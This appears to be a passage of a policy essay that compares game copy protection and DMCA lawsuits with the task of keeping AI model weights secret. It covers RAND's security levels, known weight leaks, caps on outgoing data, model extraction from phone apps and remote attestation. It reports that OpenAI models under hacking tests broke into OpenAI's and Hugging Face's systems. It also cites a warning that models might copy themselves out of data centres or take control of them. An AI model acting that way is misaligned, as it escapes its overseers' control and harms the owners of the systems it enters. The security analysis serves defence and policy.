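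Differences in release year are a bigger problem. Crack times varied with the version of Denuvo and the number of people attacking it, so games released in 2019 were likely to be cracked within days and games released in 2021 were likely to survive. Simply comparing games cracked early with those that survived would partly compare 2019 with 2021, when the pandemic had changed how much time people spent on games. Comparing games from the same year reduces this problem, but 86 games spread over more than eight years leave only about ten in each.

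The 20% figure also excludes any sales lost because of Denuvo itself. Every game in the study had Denuvo, so comparing cracked games with uncracked ones can't detect buyers it puts off. If there are such buyers, the net benefit of using Denuvo is smaller than the loss it prevents, by an amount the study doesn't measure.

The direction of the result is still believable, because piracy can reduce a game's sales only while people are buying it, and most of them buy early. The exact 20% is less certain, and it comes from cracks that anyone could run by copying a few files. Fewer paying customers would probably switch to a bypass that requires them to disable their PC's defences, so the pirated copies that appeared on release day in 2026 may have cost publishers less than the study implies.

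### Two months for a dragon

Game developers tried to delay piracy long before Denuvo. *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (Dodd, 2001) describes how the studio Insomniac protected its PlayStation game *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*. Pirates had cracked its predecessor, *Spyro 2*, in a little over a week, but they needed more than two months to produce a working crack for the new game, and another month for the European version.

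Gavin Dodd, the programmer responsible, assumed that pirates would remove the ordinary copy protection, so he added code that checked whether anyone had altered the game. When it found a change, it quietly removed eggs and gems from other levels so that the player could not progress, and it made the European version switch languages at random. Stopping the game at once would have shown crackers where to look. Crackers seldom played far enough to notice the damage, so they released cracks that seemed to work, and their users blamed faulty discs or one another. The group that finally succeeded played the game for some time before releasing its crack, to make sure it worked.

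The protection took three to four weeks of one programmer's time, slightly less than 2% of the programming budget. It also required some awkward testing, because its effects looked just like bugs. It held through a period in which, according to Dodd, most games make 30% to 50% of their total sales. *Spyro 2* had made about half of its sales in two months.

These percentages are much larger than Volckmann's 20%, but they include every sale made while no pirated copy was available. Most of those customers would presumably have paid anyway, so protection saved only the sales to people who would otherwise have taken a free copy. Dodd had no uncracked game to compare with and admitted that the effect on piracy was extremely difficult to measure. His figures do support the shape of Volckmann's curve, since a game that sells half its copies in two months has far fewer sales left to lose after that.

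Dodd's account also bears on whether the timing of cracks is random. He thought crackers worked through a queue, cracking easy games in a day and leaving harder ones until they had time, so every well-protected game would delay the cracking of others. But the longer a game remained uncracked, the more prestige the first person to crack it would gain, and the group that succeeded thanked the programmers for such interesting protection. If Dodd was right, crack dates depend on what else is in the queue and who wants to show off, and a researcher could not infer either from a game's price and ratings.

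### What the law forbids

The owner of a copy protection system can also ask a court to stop people from breaking it. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and to make or distribute tools for doing so. The ban on tools is aimed at the "break once, run everywhere" problem.

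Someone can violate section 1201 without copying anything. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and a court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device without proof of the actual loss. A person who breaks the law deliberately for profit can go to prison for up to five years for a first offence. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as encryption research. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also permit certain acts of circumvention, but cannot permit the distribution of circumvention tools.

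In January 2000, in an early test of the DMCA, film studios sued people who had posted the DVD program DeCSS online, including Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. A federal court in New York ordered Corley that August not to post the program or knowingly link to it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. By then hundreds of other websites had copies, and protesters had printed the code on T-shirts. The DMCA did not apply in Norway, where in 2003 an Oslo court and then an appeals court acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who had released the program.

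The studios did much better against companies. 321 Studios sold software called DVD X Copy in ordinary shops until a federal court ordered it to stop in February 2004, and it closed that August. In 2009 another court blocked RealDVD, a RealNetworks program that saved DVDs to a PC's hard drive. People who wanted to copy a film could still find a free program in minutes, but the law kept copying from becoming an advertised feature of mainstream products. In the inequality, the law raised *c* for everyone except people who knew where to look, for whom it stayed low.

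Sony's suit against George Hotz came too late to protect the PlayStation 3. In January 2011, shortly after fail0verflow's break, Hotz published an important key for the console. Within days, Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow under the DMCA and a computer fraud law. Hotz settled at the end of March and accepted a permanent order barring him from hacking Sony's products. But anyone could still download the key, and Sony could not change the consoles it had already sold.

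The suit also led activists using the name Anonymous to attack Sony's websites in protest. In April an intruder took data on about 77 million accounts from the PlayStation's online network, and Sony shut the network down for more than three weeks. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder or proved that the lawsuit provoked the breach.

### The suit against voices38

These suits came after the attackers had published what mattered. Denuvo's position in 2026 was different, because every new game had a new window to protect and stopping one productive cracker might protect many of them. On 14 September it sued voices38 in a federal court in California. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that the complaint lists 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*. Denuvo does not own the copyright in any of them, so it relies on section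 1201 and argues that the cracks injure its business of selling protection. Van der Sar knew of no earlier case in which Denuvo had sued a cracker in an American court.

Denuvo asked for damages and an order covering future games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) quotes voices38's reply on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

Another group took the suit more seriously. On 27 September, news spread that DenuvOwO, which had released hypervisor bypasses for more than 60 games, had disbanded. Denuvo had not sued the group, but TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a member had cited legal action as a concern. The lawsuit had removed one of Denuvo's most productive opponents in 13 days, before any court had ruled.

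The benefit to publishers was brief. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, mentions a forum user who thought others could easily take over, since every DenuvOwO release seemed to contain the source code for the bypass. ARTIFACT appeared almost at once. PlayGround.ru's *Ничего не изменилось* ("Nothing has changed") reports that it released a copy of *Ace Combat 8* two days before the game officially went on sale, so that game had no protected sales period.

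Denuvo still did not know whom it was suing. In October the court let it demand account details from the chat service Discord, Reddit, and Valve, which runs Steam. In *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, Van der Sar describes the responses that arrived by the November deadline. Discord had a deleted account with no email or internet address. Reddit raised eleven objections and provided no records. Valve supplied records for seven accounts with seven email addresses, differing billing names, and payments and logins from countries as far apart as Brazil and Kazakhstan. Someone had marked one of the accounts as deleted on the day the court approved the demands.

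In November Denuvo asked for 90 more days and turned to email providers, internet companies, a private file-sharing site and the cryptocurrency addresses that voices38 publishes. It may still identify voices38. Even if it doesn't, Van der Sar suggests, a default judgment could make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. Meanwhile, voices38 released cracked copies of *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November.

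An earlier case ended with an arrest but seems not to have lengthened the delay before games were cracked. In 2018, after a complaint from Denuvo, Bulgarian police raided a cracker known as Voksi, who then gave up cracking. Crack times fell sharply the following year, according to PC Gamer's figures, because other groups had become faster.

The law has worked best against people who sell things, since a business needs customers, payments and usually an address. Gary Bowser of Team Xecuter, the console-hacking group, received a 40-month prison sentence in 2022 and agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million. An anonymous person who gives cracks away is harder to find. But if only two people in the world have the necessary skill, arresting one could protect most new games for months. Denuvo faced so few capable crackers for much of 2020 to 2025, but by the time it sued, MKDev's explanation had made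 the skill much less scarce.

### Cheaper than stealing

The record companies eventually stopped putting copy protection (DRM) on the songs they sold online. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, explained in an open letter in February 2007 that DRM achieved little because pirates could copy CDs instead. In 2006 the record companies had sold over 20 billion songs on CDs without protection, while online shops had sold fewer than 2 billion songs with DRM. EMI, one of the four big record companies, began selling unprotected downloads in spring 2007, and in January 2009 Apple announced that its whole music catalogue would follow.

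The economist Laurina Zhang (2018), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, compared record companies that dropped DRM at different times and found that digital sales rose by about 10% when they did. Sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, perhaps because sharing helped people discover music they hadn't heard of, while the best sellers gained nothing. Biddle and colleagues were at least right in 2002 that a lock can make a paid copy less attractive than a free one.

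Better legal supply can also reduce piracy directly. In December 2007 the American broadcaster NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store after a dispute. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared piracy of NBC's programmes with piracy of other networks' programmes and found that the withdrawal raised piracy of NBC's by 11.4%, or about 48,000 downloads a day. That was roughly twice as many as NBC had been selling on iTunes. One explanation is that people who had learned to use file-sharing to replace one purchase could then download more for free. When NBC returned to iTunes nine months later, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall could have been due to chance.

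Streaming services then offered nearly all recorded music for about $10 a month, or free with advertisements. They encrypt their songs, but subscribers have little reason to break the encryption when they can already play nearly any song. In the inequality, legal supply reduced *v*, the gain from a free copy, to almost nothing.

Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel (2015) found in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* that Spotify use reduced piracy but also cut download sales by one song for every 137 streams. At $0.007 a stream, the industry earned $0.96 from those 137 streams and lost $0.82 from the missed sale. Streaming was therefore roughly neutral for revenue when they measured it. Global revenue from recorded music about doubled over the following decade, as many more people subscribed.

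The effect can reverse, as it did with films. Studios withdrew their films from shared services and started their own, so households needed several subscriptions to see what one had previously offered. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, counted about 130 billion visits to piracy sites in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024. Other things also changed in those years, and the count includes comics and books as well as video, but the increase does not suggest that streaming permanently solved the problem.

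The evidence on games is mixed. A study by the consultancy Ecorys for the European Commission surveyed about 30,000 people in six countries and estimated that illegal use of games was associated with more legal purchases, while illegal viewing of recent hit films displaced sales. The games result seems to contradict Volckmann's, but the survey covered all the games people had used over a year, while he measured new releases in their first weeks. Both results could be true if piracy introduces some people to older games and also reduces sales of new ones.

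Legal copies also compete least well with piracy on price when the product is a new game. A big game can cost $70 at release, so a free copy saves as much as seven months of a music subscription would cost. A year later the same game may cost $20 in a sale, and many people won't take much risk or effort to save that amount. It therefore makes sense for a publisher to remove Denuvo after about twelve weeks and cut the price later, since it then pays for the protection only while the high price makes piracy tempting.

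## Are model weights in a developer's data centre like a copy-protected product?

A publisher that protects a game with Denuvo still gives every customer the whole game, whereas an AI developer that keeps its model in a data centre gives customers only the model's answers. The trusted-client problem therefore hardly arises, but the developer has to keep the weights secret on its own computers. Thefts from companies' own systems are a better guide to how long the weights will stay secret than cracked copy protection on consoles and discs.

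### One theft is enough

The theft of *Half-Life 2*'s source code from Valve was one such case. Another was the theft of a signing key that Microsoft used for its online services. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used the key to forge logins and read email at about two dozen organisations, including the US State Department. A government review the following year found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

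Copied weights work exactly as well as the originals, just as a copied key does. A model thief does better than Valve's intruder in one respect, because weights are a finished product and the intruder got the code of an unfinished game.

The owner of stolen weights is also in a worse position than Microsoft was. Once Microsoft knew about the theft, it could make every copy of the stolen key useless by no longer accepting it. Stolen weights run on the thief's machines without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot disable them. The developer is then like a film studio after someone has decrypted its disc. If the thief posts the file, everyone else can use it with almost no extra effort.

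### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) studied what it would take to prevent the theft of model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment and a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

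The experts then judged how feasible each method was for RAND's five classes of attacker, which range from a lone amateur to a top-priority operation by a leading state. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for state groups, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, and suggested minimum measures for each.

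| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
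| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state groups | hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

Strong protection against one method of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A developer can guard its main servers well and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten second copy, much as the first Xbox checked every data file in its menu except the fonts. The layers of protection also have to fail separately, because if the same administrator's login opens all eight, they protect the weights no better than a single layer would.

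The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on the low tens. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

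Even a system that meets its security level will eventually fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 98% of operations by one class of attacker, and each operation is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, although they have many other targets.

### Where do developers stand?

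Public estimates put the leading developers at about SL3, but these are judgements rather than the results of inspections. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few had perhaps started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5 possible within three years, so she has contact with the companies but also a reason to stress how much work remains. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, describes the companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3 but does not explain the basis for that estimate.

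These estimates are consistent with modest progress over the year or none, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is approaching SL3 or has reached it. The label is also ambiguous, because RAND defined each level by the attackers it stops but described it with a list of measures. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee.

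Google DeepMind has said that it implemented SL2, and xAI has said that its security would stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts DeepMind's claim but judges SL2 inadequate, and it finds xAI's claim very implausible. Anthropic has gone beyond SL3 in places. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two measures that resemble ones on RAND's SL4 list: the company lets only approved programs run, and it limits outgoing data, though through the network and not yet in hardware.

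METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commit to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. SL3 is designed to stop criminals and insiders, so a developer at that level has no good reason to expect to stop a serious attempt by a state to steal its weights.

Recent lapses at Anthropic were more ordinary. In March 2026 a badly configured website system revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group could use the model but did not get a copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out again. Still, Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability,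 and the restriction failed immediately. Films and pay-TV have often leaked through a partner's access in the same way.

### Weights that have leaked

Two of the best-known leaks of model weights started outside the developer's data centre. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

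RAND cited both leaks when it warned that leading models had already got out and could not be recovered, though it treated one as debatable. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks resemble those of films from inside the industry before the DVD release. They show how quickly shared weights can leak, but almost nothing about how well data centres protect unshared weights.

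The aftermath of a smaller breach followed the "break once, run everywhere" pattern more closely. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sold access to an image generator, and its software and model weights were soon circulating online. Hobbyists blended the weights into their own models, which others copied and blended again. NovelAI was a small firm that had built its model on a free one, so we can't judge Google's defences from NovelAI's.

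Thefts by states would be much harder to see. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The number of public leaks is therefore only a minimum for the number of thefts, just as the count of public console hacks left out exploits that hackers kept private.

### Cheaper attackers

RAND graded attackers by their money and skilled staff, and AI lets them do more with both. The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Two leading models succeeded with 157 and 120 of its 898 real vulnerabilities (17% and 13%), according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit fell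 from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026.

Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into some of its own systems and later into those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained that the models were running without the safeguards of its public products and that the main model was a research prototype. This explanation is somewhat reassuring about what customers can do with OpenAI's products, but not about an attacker who holds a model's weights and can remove the safeguards. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that the ability was not a surprise, because expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

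AI lowers the first-break cost *F* by less than it lowers the cost of hacking, because hacking is only part of a theft. Suppose a $10 million operation, the budget RAND assigns to a leading state group, spends $6 million on finding and exploiting software flaws and $4 million on everything else, such as recruiting insiders and avoiding detection. If AI made the first part ten times cheaper, the operation would cost $4.6 million. The same budget would still buy about twice as many operations as before.

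Developers can use the same tools to find their own flaws first. They often have better models than the attackers do, and they can repair a server the same day, whereas Nintendo could not fix a fault in a chip it had already sold. AI might even raise *F* for a company that patches within hours, but a company that takes weeks is much more vulnerable than it was when attackers needed months to find a flaw. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that no single company can handle state attackers alone, and the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring such thefts as the top priority.

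OpenAI's incident also involved an attacker that was already inside. RAND's five classes of attacker are all groups of people, but Thiergart argues that developers should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat that might try to copy itself out of the data centre or take control of it. The history of copy protection includes no comparable threat.

### Too big to smuggle out

Weights are in one way easier to guard than a signing key, because they are far larger. RAND expected the weights of leading models to fill terabytes, while the answers that leave a data centre are mostly short texts. A developer can therefore cap the data its servers send out so that smuggling out a full copy would take a very long time.

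For example, suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the servers are allowed to send out 10 gigabytes a day. Even a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days. If the developer had a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief would have a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing undetected.

Compression weakens this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink weights much further than developers normally do. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether the limits are worthwhile, with some considering them incredibly useful and cheap and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A service that sends customers images and video needs a far higher limit than one that sends only text. Network limits also don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a drive.

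Brown and colleagues considered forensic marks in the weights a particularly attractive defence because they were cheap and effective. A mark may deter an employee or customer from leaking a copy, but it does not help recover a copy that has leaked.

Size does not protect the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a single conversation can reveal it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learns those methods may be able to train a comparable model without stealing any weights.

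### How long must the secret last?

Volckmann's estimates put the protected window for a big PC game at about twelve weeks. A model's commercial window depends mainly on how soon customers can get something as good elsewhere. The easiest case to measure is the time until a free equivalent appears. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared major open-weight releases, each with the first public closed model to score at least as high on a general index of ability. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

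On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. A model's window is therefore about as long as a game's, but it closes because free alternatives catch up rather than because most buyers have already paid.

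A thief's gain shrinks in the same way as the gain from a forged pay-TV card. Suppose a rival spends $10 million to steal a model on its release day, and a free equivalent appears 93 days later. The theft is profitable if the head start is worth more than about $108,000 a day. If the theft instead takes 60 days, only 33 days of advantage remain, and each must be worth more than about $303,000. In the smuggling example, the theft would take 200 days and finish long after the free model came out.

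This calculation can understate the window, because weights exist before the public can use the model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Someone who steals an unreleased model also gains those months, just as Valve's intruder had the code of *Half-Life 2* a year before customers did.

The lag also changes daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It could also shrink suddenly if a leading developer's weights leaked or rivals got better at distillation. The lag is supposed to help estimate the value of secrecy, but it partly depends on that secrecy.

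A model can remain dangerous after most customers have lost interest in it because a better one has come out. If it can break into hospital computers, it can keep doing so until the hospitals fix the flaws. Open-weight models also seem to trail further behind in hacking than in general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it four to seven months behind the closed leaders, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

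| Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The two hacking estimates start from different dates, so they do not show that the gap widened again. AISI measured from the release of GLM-5.2, while Barry measured from October, at least two months after GLM-5.3 came out.

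Keeping dangerous weights secret gives defenders time to make repairs. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it let selected organisations use the model to fix their software before others had a similar one. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list scores on Epoch AI's hacking index of 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3, so no open-weight model on the index had caught up six months later. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Six months is long enough to patch many programs, but it may be far too short to prepare for biological threats. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that detection and medical countermeasures take longer to scale up.

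Once someone publishes an equally capable model, guarding the older model's weights no longer prevents much harm, because attackers can download the new one. Until then, the developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. A cracked game mostly hurts its publisher, who can compare the lost sales with Denuvo's fee. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer, so a developer that considered only its own revenue would spend too little on security.

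### Is securing weights pointless?

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett argues that protecting weights will matter less as models improve. His main precedent is the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict licences, which people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded it from about 1975 to 1995. Then Linux, which anyone could read and copy, became a credible replacement, and the secret code lost most of its value.

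Muffett thinks the same thing is happening with AI, but much faster. Less than two years after LLaMA leaked, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs. He considers RAND's advice sensible for a company's strategy papers or staff records but useless for something as big as leading models. In his view, developers should publish their work and stay ahead by improving it faster than anyone else. He also thinks governments will lose their technological lead if they rely on secrecy and regulation to keep it.

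The Unix story supports him on one point. Open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the leading closed models, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes fears that cheap, capable open models will destroy the leading developers' profit margins, which could happen even if nobody stole any weights.

Unix is a weak precedent for stolen weights, though. AT&T gave the code to universities all over the world, so it leaked in the same way as LLaMA's weights. The leaks also did not end the value of Unix. Linux, which programmers wrote from scratch, took about twenty years from the start of Muffett's story to become a serious rival, and a model developer would be very happy with a lead of even one year.

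Muffett also treats weights mainly as a commercial asset. A leaked operating system let students read how it managed memory, but a leaked model with advanced hacking skills could help people attack systems before anyone has had time to fix them. His argument would be much stronger if open-weight models had caught up in these skills, but by autumn 2026 they had not.

Thiergart offers a different reason for security, which does not depend on keeping the weights secret and would hold even if China caught up or published all its models. She expects AI to take over much of the work of AI research, and thinks rival countries would then have strong incentives to sabotage each other's models and data. A few lost weeks might be impossible to make up. Many of the defences that protect weights from theft would also protect them from sabotage. How much this matters depends on her forecast of very rapid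 progress.

### What the law protects

Once weights are public, American law may protect them less than it protects an ordinary film. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are largely not copyrightable, since courts could see them as purely functional. Section 1201 of the DMCA, which Sony and Denuvo used against hackers, protects access to copyrighted works, so a developer may be unable to use it if the weights are not copyrighted. Meta sent copyright notices to have links to LLaMA removed in 2023, but a website's compliance with a notice does not show that the claim was valid.

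Trade-secret law fits better. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights in a guarded data centre should qualify. Breaking into the data centre's computers is a crime regardless of who owns the weights. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about the company's AI chips. A federal jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026.

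Trade-secret protection can end when the secret gets out. Besides its copyright suit in New York over DeCSS, the DVD industry brought a trade-secret case in California against Andrew Bunner, who had posted the program online. In 2004 an appeals court threw out the order against him because the program had spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret. A developer whose weights leaked could still sue the thief, and could probably sue a company that knowingly built a business on them in the first days after the leak. After a few months of public downloads, the developer might have no claim against anyone else.

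## What happens when protected weights run on someone else's hardware?

A developer that installs its model on someone else's machine is in the same position as a console maker, because the person who might copy the weights owns the hardware that runs them. This happens in phone apps that contain their own models, on servers at a customer's site, and in data centres that the developer rents or that are in another country. These settings differ greatly in how many people hold a copy and how well the developer can watch them.

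### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps include small models for jobs such as recognising a face or reading a bank card. A model on the phone works without a connection and keeps the user's photos off the company's servers. But anyone who downloads the app also downloads the model.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored the model without encryption, so a thief only had to unpack the app. The researchers ran some of the other apps on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted model, much as hackers had searched PCs for AACS keys. They recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tried. Some developers had encrypted a model several times, but this made no difference because the app had to undo every layer before using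 it. If the apps they tried were typical, a thief could have taken models from about 80% of the apps that had them (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

App makers often buy these models from specialist companies, which sell the same model to many customers. Eighteen of the models that Sun and colleagues recovered appeared in 347 apps, an average of about 19 apps each. An app maker gains little from protecting a model well if another has shipped the same model with weak protection.

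The warning had little effect. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found 16,500 models in about 210,000 apps released since 2020, and 49% of them had no protection. Among distinct models, the share was 34%. The unprotected share rose over the period, although encryption adds almost no delay for small models. A Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds.

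Nayan and colleagues had much less success with encrypted models. They attacked ten with the tool that Sun and colleagues had built, but did not recover any complete model. If each attempt had a 66% chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 48,000, so bad luck does not explain the result. Most of the obstacles had little to do with security, however. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they would load the model, and the tool could not reliably find where a model began and ended in memory. These obstacles would stop someone collecting models by the thousand, but a thief who wanted one particular model could open the required bank account.

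In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues present a tool that lets an attacker use an app's model without having to decrypt it. The tool finds the few functions through which the app uses its model and calls them with inputs the attacker chooses. The app then checks its licence, decrypts the model and returns an answer as usual. This worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). The attacker may not get the weights, but can still run the app on a server and offer its answers to other people.

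A phone can also run code in a secure area of its processor, but this area is usually too small and slow for a large model. Some designs therefore keep part of the model there and disguise the weights left outside. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called ArrowMatch that defeats a disguise of this kind when the developer has adapted its model from a public one. The attacker compares the disguised weights with the public originals to work out where each one belongs. Huang and colleagues still consider model theft from phones "far from trivial", because many developers use their own encryption and software.

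So far, the stakes on phones have been modest. A stolen face-recognition model may help someone fool a bank's login check, but phones cannot run developers' most capable models. Google's Gemma 4 includes general language models small enough for a phone, but Google publishes their weights, so nobody needs to steal them.

### Licensing a model like a game

Business customers may want a whole model on their own premises. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, distinguish between selling a customer the whole model and selling only the right to send it questions. They expect customers to prefer the whole model, which customers can inspect and adapt but also copy. Some customers must also keep their data on their own servers, so the model has to run there. An employee of the customer can then leak the model, as an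 employee of one of Mistral's early customers did in 2024.

Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, now sells protection for models that run on customers' hardware. According to its product page, *AI model protection to enable digital rights management*, the product ties a model to particular processors and operating systems and limits when and for how long a customer may use it. Denuvo similarly ties a game's licence to one PC. Irdeto claims that its product stops a model from running on unauthorised machines even if someone has copied or reverse-engineered the file. This would be more than Denuvo has achieved for games, and the page gives no test results to support it.

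A model may also be harder than a game to protect this way. Denuvo hides its checks among the game's instructions, so a cracker has to repair the program before it will run. Most of a model's value is in its weights, which are a long list of numbers, and the calculations that use them are usually standard. A thief who copies the decrypted weights from memory and knows the model's architecture can run the model with free software, without the protected program.

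A delay could still be useful. Free models catch up with the leading closed ones in general ability within a few months, so a lock that held for twelve weeks would cover much of a model's commercial window, as Denuvo's does for a game. Suspects would also be easier to find than voices38, because business customers have signed contracts and have known addresses.

### Sending the key only to an approved machine

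Confidential computing offers stronger protection than a software licence. It runs a program inside hardware meant to keep the program's data secret even from the machine's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, and both from whoever controls the data. For example, a cloud company could run a model on Intel processors without being able to read the weights.

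*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the protections on a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. A developer could use them to deliver weights as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the site and keeps the key.
2. The server starts the developer's program in a protected area. The processor encrypts whatever this area stores in main memory, using a key that the server's operating system never has.
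3. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The GPU produces a similar signed report. This step is called remote attestation.
4. The developer's own computer checks both reports. If the chips are genuine and the software is the approved version, it sends the key for the weights to the protected area.
5. The program decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.

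The developer can check the software before sending the decryption key, whereas a film service has to trust the customer's player. The check is reliable only if the signing key inside the processor stays secret, because anyone who obtains it can forge a convincing report for a machine that has no protection.

### A thousand dollars of equipment

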